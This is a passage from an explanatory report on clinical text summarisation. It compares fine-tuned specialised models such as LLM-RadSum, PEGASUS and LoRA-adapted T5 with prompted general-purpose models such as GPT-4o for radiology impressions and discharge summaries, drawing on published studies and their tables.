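In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives the findings of a report and the first few tokens of the radiologist's impression, then gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how little probability it gave to the token the radiologist actually used. If *x* stands for the findings and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the impression, then:

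loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log P(*y*ₜ given *x* and *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights to lower this number. The last token, *y*ₙ, is a stop token, a marker that ends the text.

Suppose the findings describe a new effusion, a normal heart and intact bones, and the radiologist's impression is only "New small left pleural effusion". After those words, a chat model might give the stop token a probability of 0.1 and a sentence about the heart a higher one. With natural logarithms, this position adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the stop token's probability to 0.9, the position adds only 0.1. This change makes the model's impressions shorter and less likely to mention a normal heart. Training on the first word changes style in the same way, because the loss is higher if the model gives more probability to "There is a new" when the radiologist began with "New".

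In fine-tuning, the radiologist's text is the only target, so adding a sentence to it can't lower the loss. Training on preferences, by contrast, scores an answer as a whole, and a longer answer may score higher. With thousands of pairs of findings and summaries, a fine-tuned model can also learn habits such as mentioning a thyroid nodule only if it is above a certain size, provided the findings give the size.

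A model can even learn one person's style from its training data. *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes twelve models trained on PET scan reports. An extra input token identified the physician who had read each scan, so that the models could learn each physician's style.

Fine-tuning gives little weight to length. In *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting*, Stergiadis, Belligoli and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns length directly only from the stop token, and that averaging the loss over all tokens dilutes this token's effect. Impressions in MIMIC-CXR average 22 tokens, so the stop token would make up about 1/23 of the terms in the loss. Stergiadis and colleagues counted it ten times, which would raise its share to 10/32.

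They tested this on news articles. They fine-tuned two models on 10,000 articles whose summaries had at most 250 characters, and prompted two OpenAI models to keep to the same limit.

| Model | Summaries over the limit |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 76.8% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 36.2% |
| T5-base, fine-tuned | 9.8% |
| T5-base, fine-tuned with extra weight on stopping | 5.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 7.6% |
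| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned with extra weight on stopping | 1.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning was therefore enough to keep most summaries within the limit. The comparison is a little unfair to the chat models, because they process text as tokens and count characters badly. The percentages also don't show how far their summaries exceeded the limit. When Stergiadis and colleagues gave the stop token 1,000 times its normal weight in fine-tuning, Llama never exceeded the limit, but its overlap with the reference summaries fell by almost a third.

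### Small models and large ones

BART, T5 and PEGASUS are encoder-decoder models. The encoder converts the whole source into vectors, and the decoder uses them to generate the summary. GPT, Llama and Qwen have only a decoder, which processes the source and the summary as one continuous text.

Encoder-decoder models suit hospitals with little computing power. One group described below fine-tuned BART-base on an Apple M3, a laptop chip. BART and the original T5 also had no preference training, so fine-tuning doesn't have to undo a tendency to give full answers. The main limitation of encoder-decoder models is input length. PEGASUS takes about 512 tokens, which is enough for a chest X-ray report but far too few for the notes from a hospital stay, although a later version, PEGASUS-X, takes 16,384.

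Larger models of this type usually do better. In *Improving Automatic Summarization of Radiology Reports through Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned T5 on Open-i, a public collection of chest X-ray reports from Indiana. ROUGE-L rose from 0.49 with 0.2 billion parameters to 0.54 with 0.7 billion and 0.61 with 3 billion. They also trained versions to fill in missing passages, first in clinical notes and then in the MIMIC chest X-ray reports, before fine-tuning. These scored 0.53, 0.57 and 0.64 at the same three sizes. This extra training helped, but less than using a larger model did.

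In *PET-F2I*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a decoder-only model, on about 41,000 PET/CT reports and tested it on 500 others. The model's results before and after fine-tuning are useful because they separate content from format.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Share of the reference's medical terms found in the output | 0.34 | 0.81 |
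| Share of the output's medical terms not found in the reference | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Adherence to the report format | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The prompt alone had already produced the right format. Fine-tuning changed the content, so that the summaries included more of the terms the radiologist had used and far fewer that the radiologist had left out. A model that had only learned to stop sooner would have lost some of the radiologist's terms. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to select content, although some of the gain must come from matching the radiologist's vocabulary, since the measure counts exact terms from a dictionary.

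Two of the results need caution. Liu and colleagues claim that their tuned model has three times the coverage of the strongest untuned model, but their table gives the untuned model 0.56, which makes the improvement about 1.4-fold. The ROUGE-L of 0.87 is also far higher than in the other studies here, which suggests that the impressions in this collection closely follow set wording.

A fine-tuned model can score highly mainly because it has learned the layout of the reference reports. Li, Renner and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that writes reports from X-ray images, raising its ROUGE-L score from 0.17 to 0.48 (*Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*). They interpret the increase as a closer match in style, not greater clinical accuracy, because the untuned model had organised its reports differently.

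### Training a fraction of the weights

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

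new matrix = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or about 0.8% as many. The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, so it can be added to *W*, but it can only change *W* in 16 independent ways. The method assumes that adapting a model to one task doesn't require more.

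At the start of training, *B* contains only zeros, so the model behaves as before. After training, the developers can add *BA* to *W* permanently, so the model runs as fast as the original. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file of trained values was 35 megabytes. A hospital could therefore keep one shared model and a small file for each department.

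*RadAdapt* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the group that later compared GPT-4 with physicians, applied the method to radiology. It adapted several versions of T5 to the CT and MRI reports in MIMIC-III, training as little as 0.32% of the parameters. The original T5-base reached a ROUGE-L of 0.34 this way, against 0.19 with the best of five prompts. Small models of that period followed prompts poorly, though, so this gap is weak evidence of how much GPT-4 or its successors would gain from fine-tuning.

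Low-rank adaptation makes training cheaper but leaves the loss as it was. The model still learns from the same pairs, including their faults.

### Training for brevity

Two recent designs target length more directly. In one, a small specialised summariser shortens what a general-purpose model has written. Included Health, an American telehealth company, uses GPT-4o to draft notes from recordings of visits, and its clinicians then edit the drafts. In *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden*, Morse, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BART-base on about 130,000 pairs of drafts and edited versions. They worked only on the section on the history of the patient's current illness.

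| Version of the history section | Average characters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's draft | 1,215 |
| Clinician's edited version | 1,169 |
| GPT-4o's draft after BART | 1,005 |

BART cut the drafts by 17%, while the clinicians it had learned from cut them by only 4%. Morse and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that clinicians also add things they remember from the visit, which offsets some of what they delete. BART's only input is the draft, so it can learn typical deletions but has no access to the details clinicians add from memory.

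The shorter notes were less repetitive and contained less about side issues, but they also lost some pertinent negatives, which are symptoms whose absence helps rule out a diagnosis. For example, a note about a cough might no longer mention that the patient has no chest pain. Morse and colleagues, who all work for the company, had not yet tested whether clinicians prefer the shorter notes.

The other design changes the loss itself. Abbas, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation*, call their method PECA. They couldn't simply penalise the number of tokens, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged, which gives training no direction to follow. They instead penalise a low probability of stopping once an answer has passed a set length:

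total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of −log P(stop) at all positions after token 64

The number λ sets how strongly the model learns to stop. Stergiadis and colleagues gave stopping extra weight only where the reference summary ends. PECA encourages stopping at every position after the 64th token, even where the reference continues, so it partly overrides the training examples.

Abbas and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 8,000 medical questions with worked answers. They then measured the length of its answers to 1,000 similar questions and its accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

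| λ | Average tokens | ROUGE-L | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 256.0 | 0.162 | 40.8% |
| 0.25 | 69.7 | 0.155 | 44.0% |
| 0.50 | 66.2 | 0.154 | 31.9% |
| 1.00 | 65.2 | 0.152 | 4.6% |

With the mildest setting, answers were 73% shorter and slightly more accurate. But 256 tokens was also the maximum the model could write, so answers from ordinary fine-tuning must have regularly hit the limit, and it is unknown how long they would have been without it. In the example Abbas and colleagues print, the ordinary model reached the limit before it named a diagnosis. The small gain in accuracy could be chance, since they trained each version only once.

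At the strongest setting, accuracy fell to 4.6%, far below chance. Most responses were one or two tokens long. These were presumably answers to the multiple-choice questions, because answers in the length test still averaged 65 tokens. ROUGE-L in the length test hardly changed, so it did not reveal the drop in accuracy.

These were answers to medical questions, not summaries. In an impression, a rule that favours stopping after a fixed length could remove the finding the radiologist mentions last, but this is untested.

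### Learning to write what the findings don't contain

Three radiologists each read 20 of RadAdapt's impressions of CT head scans and rated them well overall. They also noticed an error that shows a weakness of this kind of training. In one report, the radiologist had described a slightly dark area in the left frontal lobe and noted that there were no earlier scans to compare it with. The model wrote that the area was "consistent with prior studies". This could mislead a doctor, because an abnormality that hasn't changed is usually less worrying than a new one.

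The readers also pointed out that the radiologists' own impressions sometimes contain information missing from the findings, as in the MIMIC chest X-ray report described at the start. During training, the model must predict such statements without the facts behind them, so it can at best learn which statements usually follow similar findings. Because comparisons with earlier scans are very common in impressions, the model may write them even when no earlier scan exists.

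Giving the model more of the report should reduce the guessing. Rad AI's tuned model at Moffitt also received the reason for each scan, and radiologists rated its impressions about as correct as their own. But fine-tuning doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 23–25% in summaries of procedures that remove blood clots from stroke patients' brains.

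### Moving to another hospital

A fine-tuned model learns the conventions of its training reports, so it may do worse on reports that follow different ones. In *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned T5 on 282,525 reports from the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) Medical Center. They tested it on other reports from the center and on 59,923 reports from a public trauma hospital under the same institution. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores.

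| Type of scan | UCSF Medical Center | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 0.465 | 0.407 |
| MRI | 0.442 | 0.379 |
| Ultrasound | 0.510 | 0.246 |

The ultrasound score fell by more than half, from the best of the three to the worst. (The order of scans in the paper's abstract makes this look like the MRI result, but the results section confirms it was ultrasound.) Serapio and colleagues don't identify the cause. The second hospital's radiologists may simply word their ultrasound impressions differently, in which case the model's versions could still be clinically sound. No clinicians read the model's impressions for the second hospital, so we can't tell from the ROUGE-L scores alone how much of the fall matters to patients.

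A similar test in the RadAdapt study suggests that content plays a part. Van Veen and colleagues adapted a model to CT head reports alone, using a different method that also trains only a small number of values. ROUGE-L was 0.35 on other CT head reports and 0.28 on MRI head reports, but only 0.20 on CT reports of other parts of the body. A score for matching medical facts fell more steeply, from 0.35 to 0.16. Changing the body part did more harm than changing the type of scan. All the reports came from one hospital, so differences between hospitals can't explain the drop.

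Even at its home hospital, and after training on more than a quarter of a million reports, the UCSF model wasn't always concise. Five chest radiologists rated, and could edit, 40 of its CT impressions and 20 by their colleagues. The model's impressions averaged 3.56 out of 4 for clinical accuracy, and their colleagues' averaged 3.75. The raters changed an average of 12.3 words in the model's impressions and 5.7 in their colleagues'. In the impression rated lowest for style, the model gave the size of a lymph node and the number of the image on which a finding appeared, details that radiologists usually leave in the findings section. It also didn't say whether the findings might be a sign of spreading cancer, which was a serious omission.

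### A high score from one phrase

The most instructive failure comes from *Deep learning and abstractive summarisation for radiological reports*, in which Benzoni, Langhals and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PEGASUS on about 2,700 of the Indiana chest X-ray reports. These reports are short and simple, with a median length of 35 tokens for the findings and six for the impression. About 62% of the impressions in the validation set were some version of "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality".

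Benzoni and colleagues trained the model for 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, and scored it after each one. The version of PEGASUS that its makers had already trained to write one-line news summaries reached an early peak after six epochs. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures overlap in single words, was 0.46. The outputs the researchers read from this stage contained only statements that nothing was wrong, or no text at all.

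A model that ignores the findings can still lower its loss quickly by learning the most common impression. The most probable text is then the same stock phrase for every report.

The researchers measured the problem by treating each output as a decision about whether the report was normal. Precision is the share of the model's "normal" impressions that belonged to normal reports, and recall is the share of normal reports that got a "normal" impression. The baseline is a program that calls every report normal.

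| Model | Epoch | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "normal" | – | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| PEGASUS trained on one-line summaries | 6 (early peak) | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| The same | 23 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| The same | 200 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| General version of PEGASUS | 12 (early peak) | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| The same | 30 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| The same | 200 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

At its early peak, the first model matched the baseline's precision but had lower recall because some outputs were empty. With further training, both models got much worse and began to produce gibberish such as "Nurse Nurse...". They recovered after roughly 30 to 50 epochs and started to name actual abnormalities, such as a small pleural effusion.

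Many developers stop training when the score on the checking set stops rising, which saves time and usually prevents a model from memorising its training data. Here, stopping then could have selected the model that wrote only stock phrases. Benzoni and colleagues therefore advise against stopping too early and recommend tracking the scores throughout training. Longer training doesn't always help, however. With a tenth of the training data, neither version of PEGASUS recovered within 300 epochs. The larger version of PEGASUS-X mixed radiology with football news it had apparently seen before, and one output began "Everton defenders are grossly clear". The smaller version, with about half the parameters, improved steadily and reached the highest score of all.

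The precision and recall at epoch 200 imply that even the recovered models gave a "normal" impression to many abnormal reports, about 43% for the first model and 34% for the second. The true shares may be lower, because the researchers identified normal impressions from a list of common phrases and may have counted some unusually worded ones as abnormal. The study also used a single small collection of reports, and no clinicians rated the outputs. Still, calling an abnormal scan normal is about the worst omission a summariser can make, and a model can make it even when its scores look respectable.

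A stock phrase also makes the model appear to condense very well. Replacing 35 tokens with six gives a compression ratio of 0.17, lower than the average for radiologists in any of the collections described earlier. The phrase may be exactly what the radiologist would write for a normal report, but it doesn't summarise an abnormal one, because the model would have written it whatever the findings were.

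This casts some doubt on another result from the same Indiana collection. Lyu and colleagues found that their smallest model, after its extra preparation on chest X-ray reports, needed only five training examples to reach a ROUGE-L of 0.47, compared with 0.10 without that preparation. They present this as evidence that the prepared model learns quickly, which may well be true, since it had already seen many findings followed by their impressions. But PEGASUS got a similar score on a closely related measure by writing almost nothing except that the scan was normal. Lyu and colleagues report one score for normal and abnormal reports together, so we can't tell how much of the 0.47 comes from the same phrase.

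## Which does better in direct comparison, a general model or a specialised one?

Specialised summarisers have written better radiology impressions than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when trained on a very large number of reports. For hospital courses and discharge summaries, however, doctors have preferred GPT-4 with a worked example in its prompt to small fine-tuned models. Differences in the studies' texts, training data, prompts and scoring explain much of the disagreement.

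### Nearly a million reports against GPT-4o

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of a Specialized Large Language Model with GPT-4o*, ran the largest test that includes doctors' ratings. They built LLM-RadSum by fine-tuning Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 956,219 CT and MRI reports from one cancer hospital, then tested it on 106,247 other reports from that hospital and 17,091 from four other hospitals. They calculated F1 from the longest common subsequence, as ROUGE-L does.

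The comparison with GPT-4o used 1,800 reports picked at random from both test sets, balanced by type of scan and part of the body. Three senior radiologists and two clinicians rated the impressions. The table also draws on Carey, in *Should hospitals pursue local domain LLM adaptation for radiology reports?*, and on *Specialised AI Model Surpasses GPT-4o in Radiology Report Summarisation*.

| Measure | LLM-RadSum | GPT-4o |
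|---|---|---|
| Median F1, all 1,800 reports | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Median F1, CT | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Median F1, MRI | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Completely consistent with the report | 88.9% | 43.1% |
| Answers the clinical question | 91.3% | 72.2% |
| Safe to sign without edits | 81.5% | at most 25.3% |

The last figure for GPT-4o follows from the finding that 74.7% of its impressions had minor errors and needed small edits before a doctor could sign them. The abstract makes the gap look smaller because it gives LLM-RadSum's worst result and GPT-4o's best on the four qualities the doctors rated. It reports that more than 81.5% of LLM-RadSum's impressions met the doctors' standards and that at least 27.8% of GPT-4o's needed adjusting.

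GPT-4o's typical faults were redundancy and overemphasising negative findings. The low figure for consistency is still surprising, because radiologists at Moffitt rated GPT-4.1's impressions about as correct as their own. The low figure may reflect a stricter standard, since an impression had to be "completely consistent" to count.

LLM-RadSum's median F1 fell from 0.75 at the hospital that supplied its training reports to 0.44 at the other four. If GPT-4o scored about 0.30 at every hospital, LLM-RadSum's lead shrank from 0.45 to 0.14. This is a rough estimate, because the 1,800 reports had a different mix of scans from the full test sets. The doctors' ratings in the table pool all five hospitals, so they don't show whether the doctors' preference for LLM-RadSum also shrank. Carey quotes an editorial by the radiologist Merel Huisman, who regards LLM-RadSum as a research output and not as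 a step towards a medical device that would work generally.

The scores also varied by body part, from 0.51 for chest scans to 0.80 for breast scans, whereas GPT-4o scored below 0.35 for every body part. Radiologists probably describe some examinations in nearly standard wording, which a model can reproduce only if it has seen their reports.

Part of the gap could be due to GPT-4o's prompt, which the abstract doesn't describe. The first authors work in Tianjin and Shenyang, so the reports were probably in Chinese. In the Beijing study by Hu and colleagues, chat models wrote much more concise impressions of Chinese CT scans when given a single example report. If GPT-4o received no examples, many of the small edits may have been avoidable.

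Li, Wang and Miao (2026) used an even larger collection, with 1.87 million reports from 42 hospitals in 22 Chinese provinces. Their fine-tuned model, MIRA, handles X-rays as well as CT and MRI. Its prompt includes the hospital and type of scan, which made its impressions more similar to the radiologists' own. This is a sensible way to handle differing house styles, although it can only help fully at hospitals whose reports were in the training data. In a test on 2,327 reports, MIRA beat GPT-4o on both similarity and F1. In blinded comparisons, 24 radiologists judged MIRA's impressions only against the reference impressions, so their judgements don't add to the evidence against GPT-4o.

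### A company tests its own model

John Snow Labs, a company that develops medical language models, found a smaller advantage when it compared GPT-4o with one of its own models, which has only 8 billion parameters (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*). That model's training included summarising, so it counts as a specialised summariser, though it also answers questions.

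Physicians wrote 500 new test cases so that none could have been in either model's training data. About a quarter were summarising tasks, typically covering a patient's medical history and first symptoms, or the final diagnosis and recovery after surgery. Physicians then chose between the two models' answers without knowing which model each came from.

| Quality | Preferred the specialised model | Preferred GPT-4o |
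|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 47% | 25% |
| Clinical relevance | 48% | 25% |
| Conciseness | 42% | 25% |

In the remaining cases, they found the answers equally good or rejected both. If we leave those out, they chose the specialised model about 65% of the time on factuality and 63% on conciseness.

These results deserve less weight than those for LLM-RadSum. John Snow Labs developed the winning model, designed the test and hired the raters, who also prepared the cases. The paper describes the raters as company employees in one place and external contractors in another. The raters agreed poorly about factuality, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.08 for single raters, so the model's lead on factuality depends heavily on who did the rating. They agreed better about conciseness, but Kocaman and colleagues acknowledge training their models specifically for brevity, which may explain that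 lead. A hospital that wants short summaries might not care why the model is concise, but it can't conclude that medical training in general makes a model concise.

### Where general-purpose models come out ahead

The best-known result in favour of general-purpose models comes from Van Veen and colleagues. Physicians in their reader study judged GPT-4's summaries equal to those by medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%. GPT-4 was given as many worked examples as its prompt could hold. For each new text, software chose the most similar texts from the same collection and added them to the prompt with their summaries, so GPT-4 had examples of the local style.

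The physicians didn't see any summaries from fine-tuned models, so the study has only automatic scores for them. How they compared with prompted models depended on the number of examples in the prompt. On chest X-ray reports from Indiana, fine-tuning the stronger open models usually worked better than prompting them with a single example. With enough examples, though, most prompted models overtook the best fine-tuned one, a version of T5 with 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did best on a score for shared medical concepts. The researchers couldn't fine-tune either on their own hardware because the weights are not public. The study therefore compares large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones, which is a realistic choice for a hospital but doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

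Physicians preferred GPT-4's summaries for conciseness on patients' questions and progress notes, but not on radiology reports. GPT-4's radiology impressions averaged 47 tokens and the radiologists' 44, so length can't have been much of the problem. The rest may have been the choice of content. Van Veen and colleagues suspect the prompt, which asked for an impression "with minimal text". The other prompts were more specific, setting a limit of 15 words for patients' questions and asking for three to seven problems for progress notes. The researchers add that without a stated length, a model might occasionally write a summary longer than the original text. That gives some support to the critics' strongest complaint, but Van Veen and colleagues don't report how often it happened.

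GPT-4 probably stayed so close to the human length here because it had examples from the same collection. GPT-4.1 at Moffitt had none and wrote far more than the radiologists.

Aali, Van Veen and colleagues (2024), in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Hospital Course Summarization*, asked clinicians to compare a general-purpose model with a fine-tuned one. The researchers took discharge summaries from the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data and removed the brief hospital course from each. The models had to write it from the remaining text, such as the diagnoses, test results and discharge instructions. The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2,000 notes for each of three length ranges, and gave GPT-4 one randomly chosen example.

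The fine-tuned Llama did better on the automatic scores. Five clinicians then rated summaries of 30 notes on scales from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written each summary. The table shows how many of their scores were 3 or higher.

| Author of the hospital course | Scores of 3 or higher |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with one example | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 47% |
| Original clinician | 40% |

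GPT-4 also beat both the specialised summariser and the clinician on each quality, including conciseness. This is the clearest result against the critics, because the same readers compared summaries from all three for the same patients.

The study has limits. Three of the five raters were radiologists, who don't usually read discharge summaries to take over a patient's care. All 30 notes came from the shortest length range, up to 1,024 tokens. The original clinicians may also have included facts from other records that the raters didn't have, which could have looked like errors. None of this obviously explains why the raters preferred GPT-4 to Llama, since both models had the same input.

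In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, Rodrigues and Lopes (2025) used models to write whole discharge summaries. They took notes from 21,339 hospital stays in MIMIC-III, set aside 982 stays for testing, and used the rest to fine-tune two open models with 7 billion parameters. One doctor rated the summaries of three stays from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The last column averages those nine ratings.

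| Model | ROUGE-L | Doctor's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.082 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.081 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.100 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.102 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4, no example | 0.109 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4, one example | 0.114 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 0.128 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 0.154 | 2.4 |

Gemini with one example had the best overlap scores, while the doctor preferred GPT-4 with one example. Fine-tuning barely improved ROUGE-L. The doctor rated the fine-tuned Mistral slightly above GPT-4 without an example, but the difference means little with only three patients.

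This was a poor test of fine-tuning because the general-purpose models received a template with the headings of a discharge summary, whereas the open models, which could take less input, got only a brief instruction. It was also a poor test of condensing, because the clinicians' summaries in the test set were about as long as the notes they came from (2,081 words on average, against 2,078). A full discharge summary includes lists of drugs and results, and often facts that nobody recorded in the earlier notes. Rodrigues and Lopes attribute many of the gaps the doctor found to missing information.

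### Medical training is not summarisation training

Some comparisons that appear to favour general-purpose models use medical models that were not trained for the task being tested. Van Veen and colleagues found that Med-Alpaca, a chat model made by training Alpaca further on medical questions, summarised clinical texts worse than Alpaca did.

The largest recent benchmark, *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* (Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues, 2026), tested 62 systems on the abstracts of 1,000 biomedical papers. The reference summaries were the papers' highlights, a few bullet points that authors write for the journal. Large general-purpose models did best as a group, and a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral came first. OpenBioLLM, a medical chat model, and versions of PEGASUS trained on biomedical papers ranked near the bottom.

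Eight experts then rated two of the top-scoring systems, both Mistral models, and two of the lowest-scoring. For relevance, they gave the Mistral models about 4.1 out of 5 and the others 1.4 and 1.5. Differences this large are unlikely to be an artefact of the automatic scores.

Baumgärtel and colleagues conclude that broad training is better than narrow adaptation to a field. That may be true of ready-made medical models, but it isn't evidence against summarisers trained for the task, because the researchers tested existing models and didn't train any of them to turn these abstracts into highlights. LLM-RadSum, by contrast, was trained on almost a million examples of the task it was tested on. The texts were also published abstracts, and general-purpose models have probably been trained on a great many of those but few private hospital records. Baumgärtel and colleagues gave the same prompt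 to every system that takes one, which they acknowledge may have put some at a disadvantage.

Medical training can also change a model's score by changing how much it writes. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) tested models on discharge summaries and lowered the ROUGE scores of outputs that were too long. Meditron3 is Llama 3.1 with further medical training, and Phi4 has a similar version.

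| Model | Words | ROUGE | ROUGE after length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 316 | 0.180 | 0.169 |
| Meditron3 8B | 412 | 0.287 | 0.144 |
| Phi4 14B | 368 | 0.151 | 0.141 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 14B | 445 | 0.190 | 0.114 |

Which kind of model appears better depends on the scoring rule. In both pairs, the medical model scores higher than its general counterpart before the penalty for length is applied, and lower afterwards. The margins of error are wide enough that neither order is certain.

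### Why the results disagree

Several of the explanations overlap, as a comparison of the main studies shows. The table includes two radiology studies from earlier sections.

| Study | Source text | Reports used for training | Examples in the general model's prompt | Better word overlap | Preferred by readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | CT and MRI findings | 956,219 | Not in the abstract | Specialised | Specialised |
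| Phadke and colleagues | CT findings | Two to five years' worth | None | – | Specialised (radiologists), neither (oncologists) |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Chest X-ray findings | 3,000 | None | Specialised | – |
| Aali and colleagues | Rest of the discharge summary | 2,000 per length range | One | Specialised | General |
| Rodrigues and Lopes | Notes from a whole stay | 20,357 | One | General | General (one doctor) |

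The specialised models differed in how much data they were trained on, but that can't fully explain the results. Those that doctors preferred had learned from several years of reports or nearly a million of them, while the fine-tuned Llama that lost to GPT-4 had learned from a few thousand at most. Yet Bhattacharya and colleagues beat GPT-4 on ROUGE-L with only 3,000 reports, and Rodrigues and Lopes gained almost nothing from 20,357 hospital stays. Turning findings into an impression is a narrow, repetitive task, so a small model may need fewer examples to learn it than to learn how to write up a hospital stay.

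Longer sources also seem to favour general-purpose models. When Aali and colleagues moved from short notes to longer ones, the fine-tuned Llama's BERTScore fell and GPT-4's stayed about the same. Versions of Llama trained only on short notes did particularly badly on long ones. Developers can reduce this problem by training on notes of all lengths, which gave the best results for notes over 1,024 tokens.

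Yet the clinicians in that study preferred GPT-4 on the shortest notes, where Llama should have been at its best. And a fine-tuned model sometimes does better on long records. In the LiteMedDoc tests on heart surgery records, a fine-tuned Llama did much better than GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4o-mini was given no examples.

A better explanation for GPT-4's win may be the quality of the summaries that Llama was fine-tuned on. In the study by Aali and colleagues, only 40% of the scores for the clinicians' own summaries were 3 or higher, and the fine-tuned model's share was similar, at 47%. The model had learned to match the clinicians' summaries, but the raters did not think those summaries were very good. Radiologists at Moffitt, by contrast, thought highly of their own impressions, so a model that imitated those impressions well would also get high ratings. If this is right, fine-tuning on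 existing summaries makes most sense where doctors are already happy with them.

Overlap scores partly measure whether a model has learned the local style, so they favour specialised summarisers even when readers do not. In the study by Aali and colleagues, the model with the best automatic scores was not the one clinicians preferred. Readers can also prefer their local style. Aali and colleagues recruited clinicians from different institutions, who had no reason to favour the style of one Boston hospital. Four of the radiologists at Moffitt, by contrast, were rating a model that had learned from their own reports. Matching the local style is a legitimate advantage for a hospital that wants drafts its own radiologists will sign, but it matters much less to a family doctor who receives letters from several hospitals.

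Weak prompts may explain much of why general-purpose models do worse in radiology. The general wording of a prompt has a modest effect. In tests by Van Veen and colleagues, telling GPT-3.5 that it was a medical expert raised its ROUGE-L score on chest X-ray reports from 0.34 to 0.36, while telling it that it was a wizard in Middle Earth lowered the score to 0.28. But adding even one worked example considerably improved the score for medical concepts in almost every case.

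The choice of examples also matters. For scans that look for blood clots in the lungs, Sorin and colleagues built a bank of 11,399 past reports and gave the model the three, five or ten most similar to each new report. This brought its impressions closer to the radiologists' wording. With such a bank, a general-purpose model can draw on thousands of local reports without changing its weights. A fair comparison would give it this access, because the specialised summariser was trained on the same reports. Not every study states what its prompt contained, and *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 review, recommends that researchers specify the instructions, the output format and any examples when they compare fine-tuned models with prompted ones.

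The age of the models is harder to judge because both sides are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and LLM-RadSum's base model, Llama 2, from 2023. Developers could fine-tune a much better open model today, so replacing only the general-purpose model with a current one would give it an unfair advantage unless the fine-tuned model also got a current base. A recent publication date doesn't guarantee recent models. The discharge summary study by Rodrigues and Lopes, published in December 2025, used Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

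### Newer general-purpose models

Recent studies of newer models mostly compare them with one another or with doctors. *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one such study, published in June 2026. Karan Jani and colleagues in St. Louis built a system that summarises a chest cancer patient's history for radiologists before they read a scan. Twenty radiologists chose ten items for the summary, such as past treatments and where the cancer has spread. The system searches the record for relevant passages, and a general-purpose model fills in the items without worked examples. The researchers tested three models on 50 patients.

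| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.3% | 62.0% | 12.7 |
| o3-mini | 97.3% | 66.7% | 404 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.9% | 95.5% | 221 |

GPT-5-mini's summaries look far more complete than the older models', but the researchers based the standard for completeness on GPT-5-mini's own output. This favours GPT-5-mini, and the standard might omit facts that it missed. The accuracy figures are more trustworthy because the researchers checked the summaries by hand against the text from the record. GPT-5-mini was barely more accurate than o3-mini. The fixed list of items also set what all three models had to include, so the study provides little evidence on whether GPT-5-mini selects content better than GPT-4o did.

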